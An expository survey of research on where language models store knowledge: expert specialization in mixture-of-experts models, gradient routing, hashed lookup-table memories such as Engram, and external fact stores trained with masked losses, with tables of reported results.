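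Expert use also depends on whether the model is reading a prompt or writing an answer. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon, but its expert use changed once it began to answer the exam question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction loss by less than 10% on prompts, but by much more when the text included the model's answers.

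### A committee for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small "standing committee" of experts dominates routing whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine fields and recorded how much weight the routers in three models gave each expert. The lists of leading experts for two fields overlapped by about 87% on average. In the layers they describe in detail, the committees had two to five experts and received 30% to 70.5% of the total routing weight.

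The committees also seem to matter for performance. Suppressing the committee in just one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered the share of correct answers from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle one and 3% for a late one. In more than a third of cases, the model then gave no answer. But Wang, Xu and colleagues did not try suppressing other, equally active experts. Removing most of a layer's output could do similar damage whichever experts produced it.

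The main weakness is that the researchers generally recorded routing only at the last token of each question. At that point in a multiple-choice exam, the model is about to choose an option whatever the subject, which may be why the same experts are active. A committee that received 70% of the weight across all text would also be hard to reconcile with load balancing, which pushes experts toward equal use. Committee membership also depended on how many experts were active. When the researchers reduced that number from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained.

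Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly activated committee members, while technical terms went to a changing set of other experts. So even if the committee exists, subject knowledge could lie outside it.

### Experts the size of one neuron

Smaller experts have less room for unrelated content. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, used the smallest possible experts, each containing a single neuron. Each of these "rank-1" experts responds to one direction in the activations and adds to one direction. Their eight-layer model had 1,024 experts per layer and used four at a time.

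Ternovtsii and Bilak translated each expert's output direction into the words it promotes and examined the top ten for all 8,192 experts. About 15% had a clear category, such as European capitals or words like "before" and "after". Another 65% were moderately polysemantic, 12% mostly collected very common words and stray symbols, and 8% turned one kind of input into another, such as verb stems into suffixes. An expert with one input direction and one output direction can therefore still mix concepts, although Ternovtsii and Bilak call the experts "monosemantic by construction".

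The router placed tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and chose the experts at the smallest angles to the token. This method, called cosine routing, lets a researcher steer the model by moving a token toward a chosen expert. Steering toward an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. Blocking an expert for place names lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Rewriting the output of such an expert lowered it by 46%, with no change on control prompts.

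Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because only four of the 1,024 experts are active, so a random one is almost never in use. The researchers should have blocked a different active expert. They could also steer a model with an ordinary linear router about as strongly as one with a cosine router. The advantage of cosine routing is that a researcher can find the right expert from its position, without running test prompts. All these models had fewer than 85 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia text.

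### How far the findings conflict

| Study | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Passages with an expert's largest outputs | A narrow task |
| *RouterInterp* | Features that predict the router's choice | About 11 clusters of meaning |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | The busiest experts over a whole solution | The writer matters about as much as the question |
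| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Router weights, generally at the last token of a question | Mostly the same experts in every field |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | Words promoted by single-neuron experts | A clear category for 15% of experts |

Most of these results can be true of the same model. An expert might produce its largest outputs when closing LaTeX brackets, respond more weakly to ten other things, and always be active just before the model answers a multiple-choice question.

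The real disagreement is about whether one short label can describe an expert. *RouterInterp* has the better evidence because it tried both approaches on OLMoE. When it labelled experts from the passages with the largest outputs, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. Such a label may accurately describe the expert's strongest activity, but removing the expert because of it would also remove much else.

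Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, help explain why some studies find subject specialists and others do not. They scored every neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output on a given kind of text, such as medicine, mathematics or code, then compared the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Across six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24%. Two random selections would share about 6%.

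Each expert served several subjects, but the neurons important to only one subject were spread unevenly among the experts. For a typical subject, 13 to 23% of the experts held 66 to 83% of these neurons. The router also tended to send more of the subject's text to those experts. So a model can use certain experts more for medical text even if no expert handles only medical text.

Part of this pattern comes from the scoring, because a neuron scores higher on medical text if the router uses its expert more often there. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert was used, the median correlation between an expert's neurons and its routing fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, but it remained positive in every model.

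The neurons also differed with the form of the task. For the same content, those for free-form text and those for multiple-choice questions overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 61 to 67% for two samples in the same form. This resembles what Elhelo and colleagues found for single facts in dense models, and it fits the copying account.

### Training that assigns data to parameters

In the language models above, the division of labour emerged during training. Developers can also decide which parameters learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing how a network learns and leaving its predictions alone. During training, a network first makes a prediction and then passes corrections, called gradients, back through its layers. Gradient routing replaces an activation *a* with

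*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*a*)

where "stop" passes the value forward but blocks the correction. The result equals *a* whatever the value of *m*, so the prediction is the same. But if *m* is 0, the weights that produced *a* learn nothing through that activation. The developer sets *m* separately for each part of the network and each kind of data.

In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 trained only the first half of these numbers, and images of 5 to 9 trained only the second half. The training also penalised large values. A separate decoder that used only the second half could rebuild images of 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

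The researchers also trained a 303-million-parameter language model so that, in 13 of its 20 layers, corrections could pass through only one entry of the residual stream whenever the next token was "California". Adding a single number to that entry then made the model write about California. The entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not assigned those words to it. This effect, which they call absorption, is useful for removing a whole topic when only some of the data has labels, but it means the entry does not represent California alone.

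Restricting what parameters learn does not always make them safe to remove. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried a similar method on text that a model memorises through repetition, training one set of neurons on repeated passages and another on all other text. The model learned general language more slowly because neither set learned from all the text. Deleting the neurons trained on repeated passages also made its predictions on new text worse. Both sets had contributed to every prediction during training, so the general neurons had come to depend on the deleted ones.

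Their own method gives each repeated passage a set of neurons that are active only for that passage, while shared neurons learn from all the text. What the shared neurons memorise about one passage tends to fade as they train on the next. The passage's own neurons change only when that passage appears, so the memorised text accumulates there. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching these neurons off closed more than half of the gap in prediction loss between repeated and unseen passages. General predictions were as good as after ordinary training. Part of the gap remained, so the shared neurons had still memorised some of the text.

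Wang, Bhagia and Min applied the same idea to whole subjects, without labelling them. Their model, EMO, has 14 billion parameters and uses about one billion per token. For each training document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and puts the experts with the highest averages in a pool. It must then choose every token's experts from that pool. Pool size varies at random between documents, so that the model learns to work with pools of different sizes.

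Researchers compared EMO with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model that had the same architecture and trained on the same trillion tokens. When they grouped tokens by routing, the ordinary model's groups were mostly types of word, such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's were subjects, such as health, or US politics and elections. They then kept only the experts most relevant to each field of an exam and deleted the rest.

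| | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in score with 25% of experts kept | About 10 points | About 1 point |
| Drop in score with 12.5% of experts kept | About 15 points | About 3 points |
| MMLU score of the full model | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| Average of five text-generation tests, full model | 59.7 | 57.9 |

This comparison helps to judge the effect of retrieval cost because both models use the same number of experts per token. Assigning documents to pools produced the separation without lowering the computation per token. Gradient routing provides similar evidence, since it leaves the computation behind each prediction unchanged. The comparison also suggests that small batches only partly explain why ordinary experts do not specialise by subject. The ordinary model computed its load-balancing penalty over many documents, yet its routing still followed types of word.

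EMO has slightly less general ability than the ordinary model, scoring a little lower on four of five groups of tests. Each of its pools also covers much more than a single fact. The deletion test measured only what the remaining experts could do, not whether deleting the medical experts would remove medical knowledge from the rest of the model. In an early attempt to change one subject separately, Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a group of 32 experts further and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the 32 experts on their own.

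## What moves into a lookup table placed inside the network?

EMO separated subjects without making retrieval more efficient. A lookup memory is designed for efficient retrieval: the network reads only a few rows of a large table for each token. If efficient retrieval separates concepts, the effect should be easy to see here.

### From a phrase to a row

The best-known design is Engram, which Cheng and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2026. DeepSeek has since used it in a released model. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 196 billion parameters in its tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network, known as the backbone.

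Suppose this model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales", and each word and the comma is one token. At "Wales" it takes the last two, three and four tokens: "of Wales", "Princess of Wales" and ", Princess of Wales". It ignores differences such as capital letters. There are far too many possible phrases to give each one a row, so the model uses hash functions. A hash function is a fixed piece of arithmetic that turns a phrase into a number. The number looks random, but the same phrase always produces the same one. For each phrase length *n* the model has eight tables, numbered *k* = 1 to 8, and each has its own hash function:

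row number = hash*ₙ,ₖ*(last *n* tokens)

Across the three phrase lengths, the model retrieves 24 rows of 256 numbers each and joins them into one long vector *e*. It does not search for the rows, so a larger table needs no more arithmetic per token.

A gate then sets how much of this vector enters the residual stream. Leaving out some refinements, the formulas are

gate = σ(*h* · *Ke* / √*d*)

addition to the residual stream = gate × *Ve*

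where *h* is the token's current vector, *d* is the number of entries in it, *K* and *V* are trained matrices, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model first rescales *h* and *Ke* to a standard length, so the gate depends on how well their directions match. At right angles the gate is 0.5, and it approaches zero as they point in opposite directions.

The first set of tables is in the second layer, so one round of attention may already have carried information from "Diana" to "Wales", and the gate can use it. The row numbers don't depend on "Diana", because even the longest phrase used to compute them goes back only as far as the comma. The lookup therefore returns the same 24 rows for every Princess of Wales, and the backbone has to determine which one the text refers to.

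Because the row numbers depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the layer uses them. Cheng and colleagues attached a 100-billion-parameter table to two dense models this way, and the models lost less than 3% of their speed.

An earlier design, the product-key memory of 2019, finds its rows by content. As Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, explain, the network computes a query from its current state, compares it with a key for every slot, and reads the slots that match best. With a million slots that would take a million comparisons. The design therefore splits the query into halves *q*₁ and *q*₂, and builds each slot's key from one of 1,000 first halves *a* and one of 1,000 second halves *b*:

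score of slot (*i*, *j*) = *q*₁ · *aᵢ* + *q*₂ · *bⱼ*

This lookup takes only 2,000 comparisons, but slots that share a half-key also share part of their score, as in Monet's method of choosing experts. A product-key memory could in principle send "JFK" and "President Kennedy" to the same slot, whereas Engram's hash functions could do so only by chance.

### How much to store, and what it frees

Cheng and colleagues tested how large the table should be. They held a model's total and active parameters fixed and varied how they divided the spare parameters, those the model does not use on a given token, between experts and a table. In models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, with about a tenth active, prediction loss was lowest with 20 to 25% of the spare parameters in the table. In the larger model, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109, which is about 1.4% lower perplexity.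 A model with 60% of the spare parameters in the table still did about as well as one with experts alone.

Some of a network's capacity works better as plain storage than as experts, but the added storage improved reasoning more than factual recall. The researchers compared two 26.7-billion-parameter models, one of which had a table in place of 17 of the 72 experts in each layer. With the table, the score on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and works, rose only from 19.2 to 19.4, and the score on the trivia test TriviaQA rose from 48.8 to 50.7. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, the score rose from 50.9 to 55.9. If the table's main benefit were more room for facts, PopQA and TriviaQA should have improved most.

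The researchers' explanation is that the table effectively makes the network deeper. An ordinary model spends its first layers assembling names, while a table supplies the result at once. They compared the two models' vectors at the last token of named entities and found that layer 5 of the model with a table most resembled roughly layer 12 of the model without one. The model with a table therefore has about seven more of its 30 layers left for the rest of the work. However, a table of phrases should help most at the ends of names, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere in a text.

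The evidence on placement is also mixed. In a 12-layer model, Cheng and colleagues found that a single table worked best in layer 2 and less well in deeper layers, as one would expect if the table saves the early layers some work. But *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that none of the depths tested, from layer 1 to layer 25, was consistently best. Because a table in layer 25 cannot save layer 3 any work, saving the early layers work cannot be the only benefit.

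### Silencing the table

The main evidence that facts move into the table comes from an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues suppressed the table's output in their trained 26.7-billion-parameter model and left everything else unchanged. The model kept only 29 to 44% of its score on factual benchmarks, with TriviaQA the lowest, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

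Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, repeated the experiment on two released models by setting every row to zero.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Share kept | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 52.4 → 15.6 | 30% | 39.6 → 26.7 | 67% |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 32.7 → 23.4 | 71% | 32.9 → 27.8 | 84% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 82.8 → 68.4 | 83% | 75.4 → 65.7 | 87% |
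| CMMLU (exam in Chinese) | 89.5 → 81.4 | 91% | 88.8 → 84.3 | 95% |

On TriviaQA, the first Engram model kept 29% of its score and DeepSeek's released model kept 83%. The released model is far larger and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 262 billion, so its backbone probably also learned most well-known facts. That would fit the copying account, in which the facts people ask for most have the most copies. In the released model, the table is the main store only for obscure subjects.

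Silencing the table is a crude test. The backbone never trained without the table, so part of the damage may come from the unfamiliar state rather than from missing facts. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and focus on facts and reading comprehension because those results are clearest. The good reading scores show that the backbone still works in general, but the answer to a reading question is in the passage, so the task depends less on recognising names.

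In a gentler test, Chen and colleagues compressed each number in DeepSeek's tables to about one bit, which left an error equal to 27% of a row's squared length. The gates hardly changed, with correlations of about 0.99 or higher, so the backbone was running close to normally. TriviaQA scores did not fall. PopQA scores fell by 3.9 points overall, 6.2 for the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 for the most popular. In the Qwen model, the most popular quarter also lost least, but the loss was largest in the second-least popular quarter. This test is better evidence that the rows hold information about obscure names, because the model stayed closer to the state it was trained in.

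One example is the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" With intact tables the model correctly answers "Anthony Burgess", and with compressed tables it answers "Ellen Gilchrist". In one of the model's four parallel residual streams, the gate is 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a sample of 115 million tokens, the two-token rows for "The" appeared about half a million times, and those for the title appeared at most 15 times.

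The pattern held across 4,000 PopQA questions. Chen and colleagues weighted each lookup mainly by its squared gate and the size of its row. For two-token phrases in the first set of tables, rows that came up more than 1,000 times in the sample accounted for 32% of lookups but only 4% of the total weight. Rows that never came up in the sample accounted for 14% of lookups and 23% of the weight.

None of this shows that the author's name is in the table. The rows for "Pianoplayers" could hold "novel by Anthony Burgess", or only a clear signal that this title has appeared, which later layers use to look up the author. Damaging the rows would produce a wrong author in either case. A probe trained to predict authors from the rows alone, and tested on titles outside its training set, would help distinguish the two. If it succeeded, the fact would be in the table, but if it failed, the table might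 still hold the fact in a form the probe could not read.

### Rows belong to wordings

Each row has a number, so an engineer can find it, read it and overwrite it. This is the clearest case so far of a network with identifiable storage locations. But a row does not correspond to a single concept, because hashing assigns multiple phrases to the same row.

DeepSeek's tables have about 16 million rows each. If the training text contained ten billion different three-token phrases, about 600 of them would share each row. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost always have different rows in the other seven, so the eight rows together identify the phrase. An engineer who overwrote all eight rows for "Princess of Wales" would also change an eighth of the three-token data for about 5,000 other phrases. This resembles superposition, except that phrases share rows at random, so related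 phrases are no more likely to overlap than unrelated ones. One editing method, *EngramEdit* (2026), avoids the problem by storing its changes outside the table, under the exact tokens of each phrase.

One way to avoid collisions is to give important phrases private rows. Lin (2026) tested this in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, giving private rows to the 100,000 most common phrases of each length while keeping the total parameter count the same. For two-token phrases, these covered about 55% of lookups. The validation loss was 4.4799 with private rows and 4.4809 without, a difference about a tenth as large as the variation between runs. Lin suggests that the noise from collisions may even help training. The model was small, with a 185-million-parameter backbone, and was trained on only 82 million tokens. Common phrases were also probably the wrong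 ones to protect, since they carry little weight in DeepSeek's released model. Still, the experiment found no sign that training favours giving each phrase its own row.

Finding rows by wording should also affect which questions a table can help with. The following are predictions from the design, not experimental results:

- A question, a multiple-choice item and a true-or-false statement about *The Pianoplayers* all contain the title, so they all read the same rows for it. A fact stored there should be less tied to one format than the facts that Elhelo and colleagues removed from dense models.
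- "Which novels did Anthony Burgess write?" reads the rows for Burgess, so the reverse of a fact still needs an entry of its own.
- In "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?", the boss's name never appears. The model has no phrase to look up for the second step, however many tables it has in later layers, unless it first writes the name down.
- "JFK" and "President Kennedy" need separate copies of anything the table is to supply for both.

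### One word, several senses

A phrase can also have several meanings, and Engram's gate can do little about that. The gate scales a row's contribution up or down to suit the context. Chen and colleagues found that the squared gate value for one "a good" row was 57 times as large in a sentence about "a good holiday" as in one about "a good and clear reason". But the gate cannot change what the row contains. If a row for "river bank" or "the bank" mixes two ideas, the gate scales both together.

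*MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) gives each token several slots instead of one row. The token determines the group of slots, and a small router uses the network's current state to select which slots in the group to read, usually two. The paper examines the words "bank", "bug" and "drive" in a single attention head of a model with a Qwen-style backbone. Prompts that used a word in the same sense led to the same slot, and a prompt that used it in a different sense led to another.

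A broader test used 670 pairs of sentences from a standard dataset. The sentences in each pair share a word, used in either the same sense or two different ones. The model had 144 places where a router chose slots. At 117 of them, the router's weights differed more, on average, when the senses differed than when they matched. At 110 of them, the chosen slots overlapped more when the senses matched. If sense had no influence, one would expect about 72 in each case.

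This is reasonable evidence that slot choice tracks meaning to some degree. But the counts record only the direction of each difference, so a place where sense barely affects the choice counts as much as one where it determines it. The 144 places are also in one network and process the same sentences, so they are not independent tests. The router's input is a state in which the backbone has already used context to tell the senses apart, so the experiment shows that the table can use a distinction the network has already made. Li and colleagues note that they have not intervened on the slots to test whether this sorting affects the model's answers.

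Sorting by context also improved predictions only slightly. In one set of small models, the loss in bits per byte was 0.8785 with no table, 0.8633 with one fixed entry per token, and 0.8621 with slots chosen by context and the same number of table parameters. The fixed table alone therefore gave more than 90% of the improvement. In a larger Qwen-style model, the context-dependent version had a slightly higher loss than the fixed one, 0.7461 against 0.7427, but a better average benchmark score. The small models also didn't need a separate group of slots for each token. They did as well or slightly better when pairs of similar tokens, such as "cat" and "cats", shared a group with twice as many slots.

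Another design, *Lngram* (2026), computes the row number from the network's internal state instead of the wording. Different wordings could then lead to the same row, as in a product-key memory, but a person can no longer work out from the text alone which row the network will read.

### When the network does without the table

Training does not always move anything useful into a lookup table. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models with hashed tables much like Engram's, whose gates nearly closed during training. After the final stage of training, no average gate value was above 0.0141. The tables changed the residual stream by less than 0.85% of its length, and removing them had almost no effect.

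The report attributes this to collisions, since each table had only about 1.7 million rows for 805 billion tokens of training text. It also cites the first two layers, which already combined each token with the three before it, so the network had computed much of what the table could offer before the first lookup. The second explanation seems more important, because Cheng and colleagues' 26.7-billion-parameter model came to depend heavily on tables of similar size, though it trained on a third as much text.

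Zhao and Jones saw something similar with a different kind of memory, a product-key table that updates as the model reads a document. In models with unrestricted attention, which could already look back at the whole passage, the gates for this table stayed near zero. When Zhao and Jones limited attention to the last 512 tokens during most of training, the models used the table more. In both cases, when another part of the network could already do the same job, little content moved into the memory, even though reading from it took little compute.

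A lookup table can also lower accuracy even when the network uses it. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added lookup memory to two existing language models and tested them on biology and chemistry problems. On questions about laboratory protocols, memory raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 46 to 53% and left Qwen3-8B's at 60%. On a test of understanding molecules, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 63 to 56%, although that difference is not much larger than the variation between runs.

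The worst result came from combining memory with light fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B then answered 39% of the protocol questions correctly, compared with 60% with fine-tuning alone. Bi and colleagues also built a router that uses features of the question to control whether the memory is on, in which layers and how strongly. With the router, accuracy recovered to 61%.

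## Does training with an external store take facts out of the weights?

An external store can hold plain text, so an engineer can read, correct or delete its entries, whereas the rows of a lookup table inside a network are trained numbers that a person cannot read directly. But adding a store removes nothing from the model's weights, so a fact deleted from the store may remain in the weights. Whether it does depends mainly on when the model gets the store and on what the training loss rewards.

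### Three ways to combine a model with a store

The simplest way to give a model an external store is to add it after training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps everything it memorised in pretraining, and its answers can draw on those memorised facts instead of the passages or mix the two.

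REALM (2020) and RETRO (2022) brought retrieval into pretraining. REALM trained the search program together with the language model, and RETRO gave the model extra attention layers for reading passages. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) says such methods reduce memorisation, but lists both models as still keeping knowledge in their weights. This is unsurprising, because the loss rewards a correct prediction whether the model read the answer or remembered it.

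Zhao and colleagues' own method removes the reward for remembering. Take the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." Before training, an annotator model inserts a lookup in front of the date:

Napoleon was born on (look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

The date now appears twice, first as the answer from the database and then as part of the original sentence. The training loss is

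loss = −sum over tokens of *m* × log *p*(token, given all earlier tokens)

where *m* is 0 for the database's answer and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. The model therefore gains nothing by predicting the first copy of the date. It does train on the second copy, but it can get that one right by copying the first. It also trains on the query, so it has to learn that people have birth dates and that this is the place to ask for one.

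An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), uses Napoleon as an example to explain which knowledge should be kept in the weights and which in the store. The weights should hold the common knowledge that he had a mother who gave birth to him at some place and time, while the store should hold her name, the place and the date.

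When the trained model writes a query, a program compares it with the database entries and inserts the answer from the closest match, or the word "unknown" if nothing is close enough. The database holds 54.6 million facts from about three billion tokens of Wikipedia.

Zhao and colleagues trained four models with 124 to 382 million parameters to look up facts in a database, and compared each with the same network trained on the same text without lookups. They had the models write short biographies and measured the percentage of claims that a trusted source supported. For the largest model, lookups raised this score from 14.0% to 31.9%, close to the 34.0% of Llama 2 7B, which is 18 times as large. On PopQA's questions about obscure subjects, the score rose from 22.7% to 50.8%. The researchers also tried moving only some of the facts to the database, starting with those that were hardest for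 the ordinary model. Each increase in the share of facts moved improved both predictions and factual accuracy.

### Queries without words

A database of this kind can hold only facts made up of an entity, a relation and a value. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. Its annotator marks any stretch of text that states a fact, and a second model writes a question that the marked text answers. The language model learns to produce a marker where a fact should come, and its internal vector at that marker is the query. The loss again excludes the marked text.

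The questions teach the model to form useful queries. If *f* is the vector at a fact's marker and *q* is the model's vector at the end of the matching question, then

query loss = −log [exp(*f* · *q* / τ) / sum over all questions *q′* in the batch of exp(*f* · *q′* / τ)]

where τ is a small constant. This loss is low when *f* points toward its own question and away from the others. Training also applies the same formula in the other direction, from questions to facts, and adds a quarter of the average to the prediction loss. Two sentences that call for the same fact should then produce similar vectors, because both lie close to similar questions.

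After training, the researchers run the model over the whole corpus. For every marked fact, they save the vector as a key and the text as its value. To answer a question, the model produces a marker, a search program finds the nearest key, and the text stored under that key goes into the model's context.

Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters on Wikipedia, and another 360-million-parameter model on 90 billion tokens of web text. The web-text model scored 36.9% on TriviaQA, while an ordinary model trained on the same text scored 18.6%. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions, they scored 21.7% and 1.3%, respectively.

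Adding RAG to the ordinary model after training also worked well, raising its TriviaQA score to 42.5%, higher than Co-LMLM's, and its SimpleQA score to 15.3%. Accuracy is therefore a weaker reason to mask the loss than the effect on what remains in the weights.

### Switching off the store

Both groups tested their models without the store. Feldman and colleagues did this by blocking the marker that starts a lookup. Scores fell sharply, and they conclude that knowledge had moved from the weights to the store.

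However, the size of that fall shows how much the model relies on the store. Estimating how much the training kept out of the weights requires comparing the model without its store to the ordinary model.

| Model | Test | Ordinary model | Store on | Store off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382M, Wikipedia | T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, Wikipedia | T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
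| Co-LMLM, 360M, Wikipedia | TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, web text | T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, web text | TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, web text | PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |

On TriviaQA, the web-trained model lost 27.7 points without its store, but 18.3 of those points were its lead over the ordinary model. The remaining 9.4 points, about half of the ordinary model's score, are the better estimate of what masking kept out of the weights. In T-REx, a model completes statements such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", where the answer is "actor". Without their stores, the Co-LMLM models reached 59% and 66% of the ordinary score, and Zhao and colleagues' model reached 74%.

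Some of what remains is probably guesswork. A model that has never come across Sahni could still reasonably guess "actor" for an Indian with an encyclopedia entry. PopQA seems to allow even more guessing, since Zhao and colleagues found that versions of GPT-2 with 124 and 774 million parameters both scored 18.5%. The 17.3% in the table may therefore reflect very little knowledge.

The test could also miss facts that are still in the weights. A model that has always looked up dates before giving them has had little practice giving them without a lookup. Elhelo and colleagues also found that dense models can fail to give a fact in one format but give it in another. Researchers could check for this by briefly training the model to answer without lookups on one set of facts, then testing it on a different set. If its scores on the second set rose to the ordinary model's level, those facts were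 already in the weights.

Zhao and colleagues also tested directly for memorisation. They trained a model on facts about invented authors and tracked how well it could predict the database's answers. It soon predicted them well under ordinary training, but its predictions stayed poor throughout when the answers were masked.

But the mask covered every mention of those facts, and in real text it would miss some. Feldman and colleagues checked their annotations in 25 Wikipedia articles and found that the annotator had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If it misses mentions at random, a fact that appears 100 times in the training text has about three unmasked mentions, and one that appears 10,000 times has about 260. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research that says a model may need to see a fact a few hundred times to learn it well. The most frequently mentioned facts could therefore still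 enter the weights, especially because training goes through the same text several times.

Masking also has to start early. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) applied it after pretraining. It fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on paragraphs with built-in queries to a knowledge base, and masked the answers. On paragraphs about new subjects, the average perplexity was 5.89, compared with 7.03 for models fine-tuned on the same text without queries. When every query failed, it was 7.40, which includes a penalty for the wasted query tokens. So the models did nearly as well without the knowledge base as models that had never used one. Perplexity is a rough measure of factual knowledge, because most words in a paragraph are not facts, but there is no sign that late masking erased what pretraining had stored.

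Crespin and colleagues wanted the model to keep facts in its weights. They made 10% of the queries fail during training so that the model would learn to use its weights when it couldn't retrieve an answer.

### Deleting an entry

Such a fallback helps when the store is incomplete but is a drawback when someone has deliberately deleted an entry. KARLA then answers from its weights, and so does Co-LMLM when no key is close enough. Zhao and colleagues' model instead receives the word "unknown", which they had not trained it to handle. In both masked-pretraining designs, a search for a deleted fact can also return a similar remaining entry.

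The standard test of deletion, TOFU, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. The aim is to make a model forget ten of them (5%) so thoroughly that a statistical test cannot distinguish it from a model that never trained on those ten. A *p*-value below 0.05 means the test found a difference. "Utility" combines several measures of how well the model answers questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world.

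| Method | *p*-value | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the ten authors | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Delete the database entries | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| NPO, which retrains the weights | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | Far below 0.05 | 0.58 |

In this test of a one-billion-parameter model by Zhao and colleagues, only deleting entries, of the three deletion methods, passed without a large loss of utility. Some of the utility measures are not strictly comparable across methods, because the model with lookups is scored on annotated text. The test is also an easy case for a database. It uses invented authors, so pretraining had put nothing about them in the weights, and the researchers assumed that the database contained every fact and that they knew which entries to delete.

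In a realistic store, one fact can have many entries. Co-LMLM saves one for every marked mention, about 240 million for Wikipedia and 2.2 billion with the web text added. Every sentence that gives Napoleon's birth date would have its own entry, so deleting one would leave the rest. Copies of a fact inside a network cause the same problem, although the store's designers chose to keep its copies. Copies are easier to deal with in a store, because an engineer can search the text for "August 15, 1769", and each entry is linked to its source document.

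An external store avoids the extra copies of a fact that layer order can force on a transformer. A model can call the store at any point in its answer, so "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" takes two calls to one set of entries. Zhao and colleagues changed facts in a database and asked their 382-million-parameter model 1,000 questions that each required several facts. It answered 69.6% in line with the changes, compared with 61.8% for the best competing method, which used a seven-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had the advantages of training on 5,334 questions of the same kind and using the benchmark's own database, which had no errors or gaps. Still, changing an entry once was often enough to change the answers that depended on it, which researchers find much harder to achieve by editing facts in a model's weights.

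### Does a network have to run out of room?

The mask forces a network to look facts up. A network might also learn to do so because it lacks the room to memorise them. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove that room must run out eventually. Suppose a model has *P* parameters of *b* bits each. It can then be in at most 2^(*bP*) different states. Each possible collection of facts needs a different state, because a model in one state gives only one set of answers. Hence

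*P* ≥ (number of people × bits needed per person) / *b*

In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, each person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Specifying all four takes 2.8 + 14.0 + 7.7 + 6.6 ≈ 31 bits. Language models in practice store about two bits per parameter, so a model would need at least 15.6 million parameters to store these facts for a million people, or about four parameters per fact. The small transformers they trained to memorise such facts needed about eight parameters per fact.

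A second theorem concerns a model that can query a database. To answer "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", the model must identify the question as one about a birthplace, write the fixed part of the query, copy the name from the question, and copy the database's answer into a sentence. Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer of at most eight layers that does this. Its size grows with the square of the number of attributes, such as birthplace and occupation, but does not depend on the number of people.

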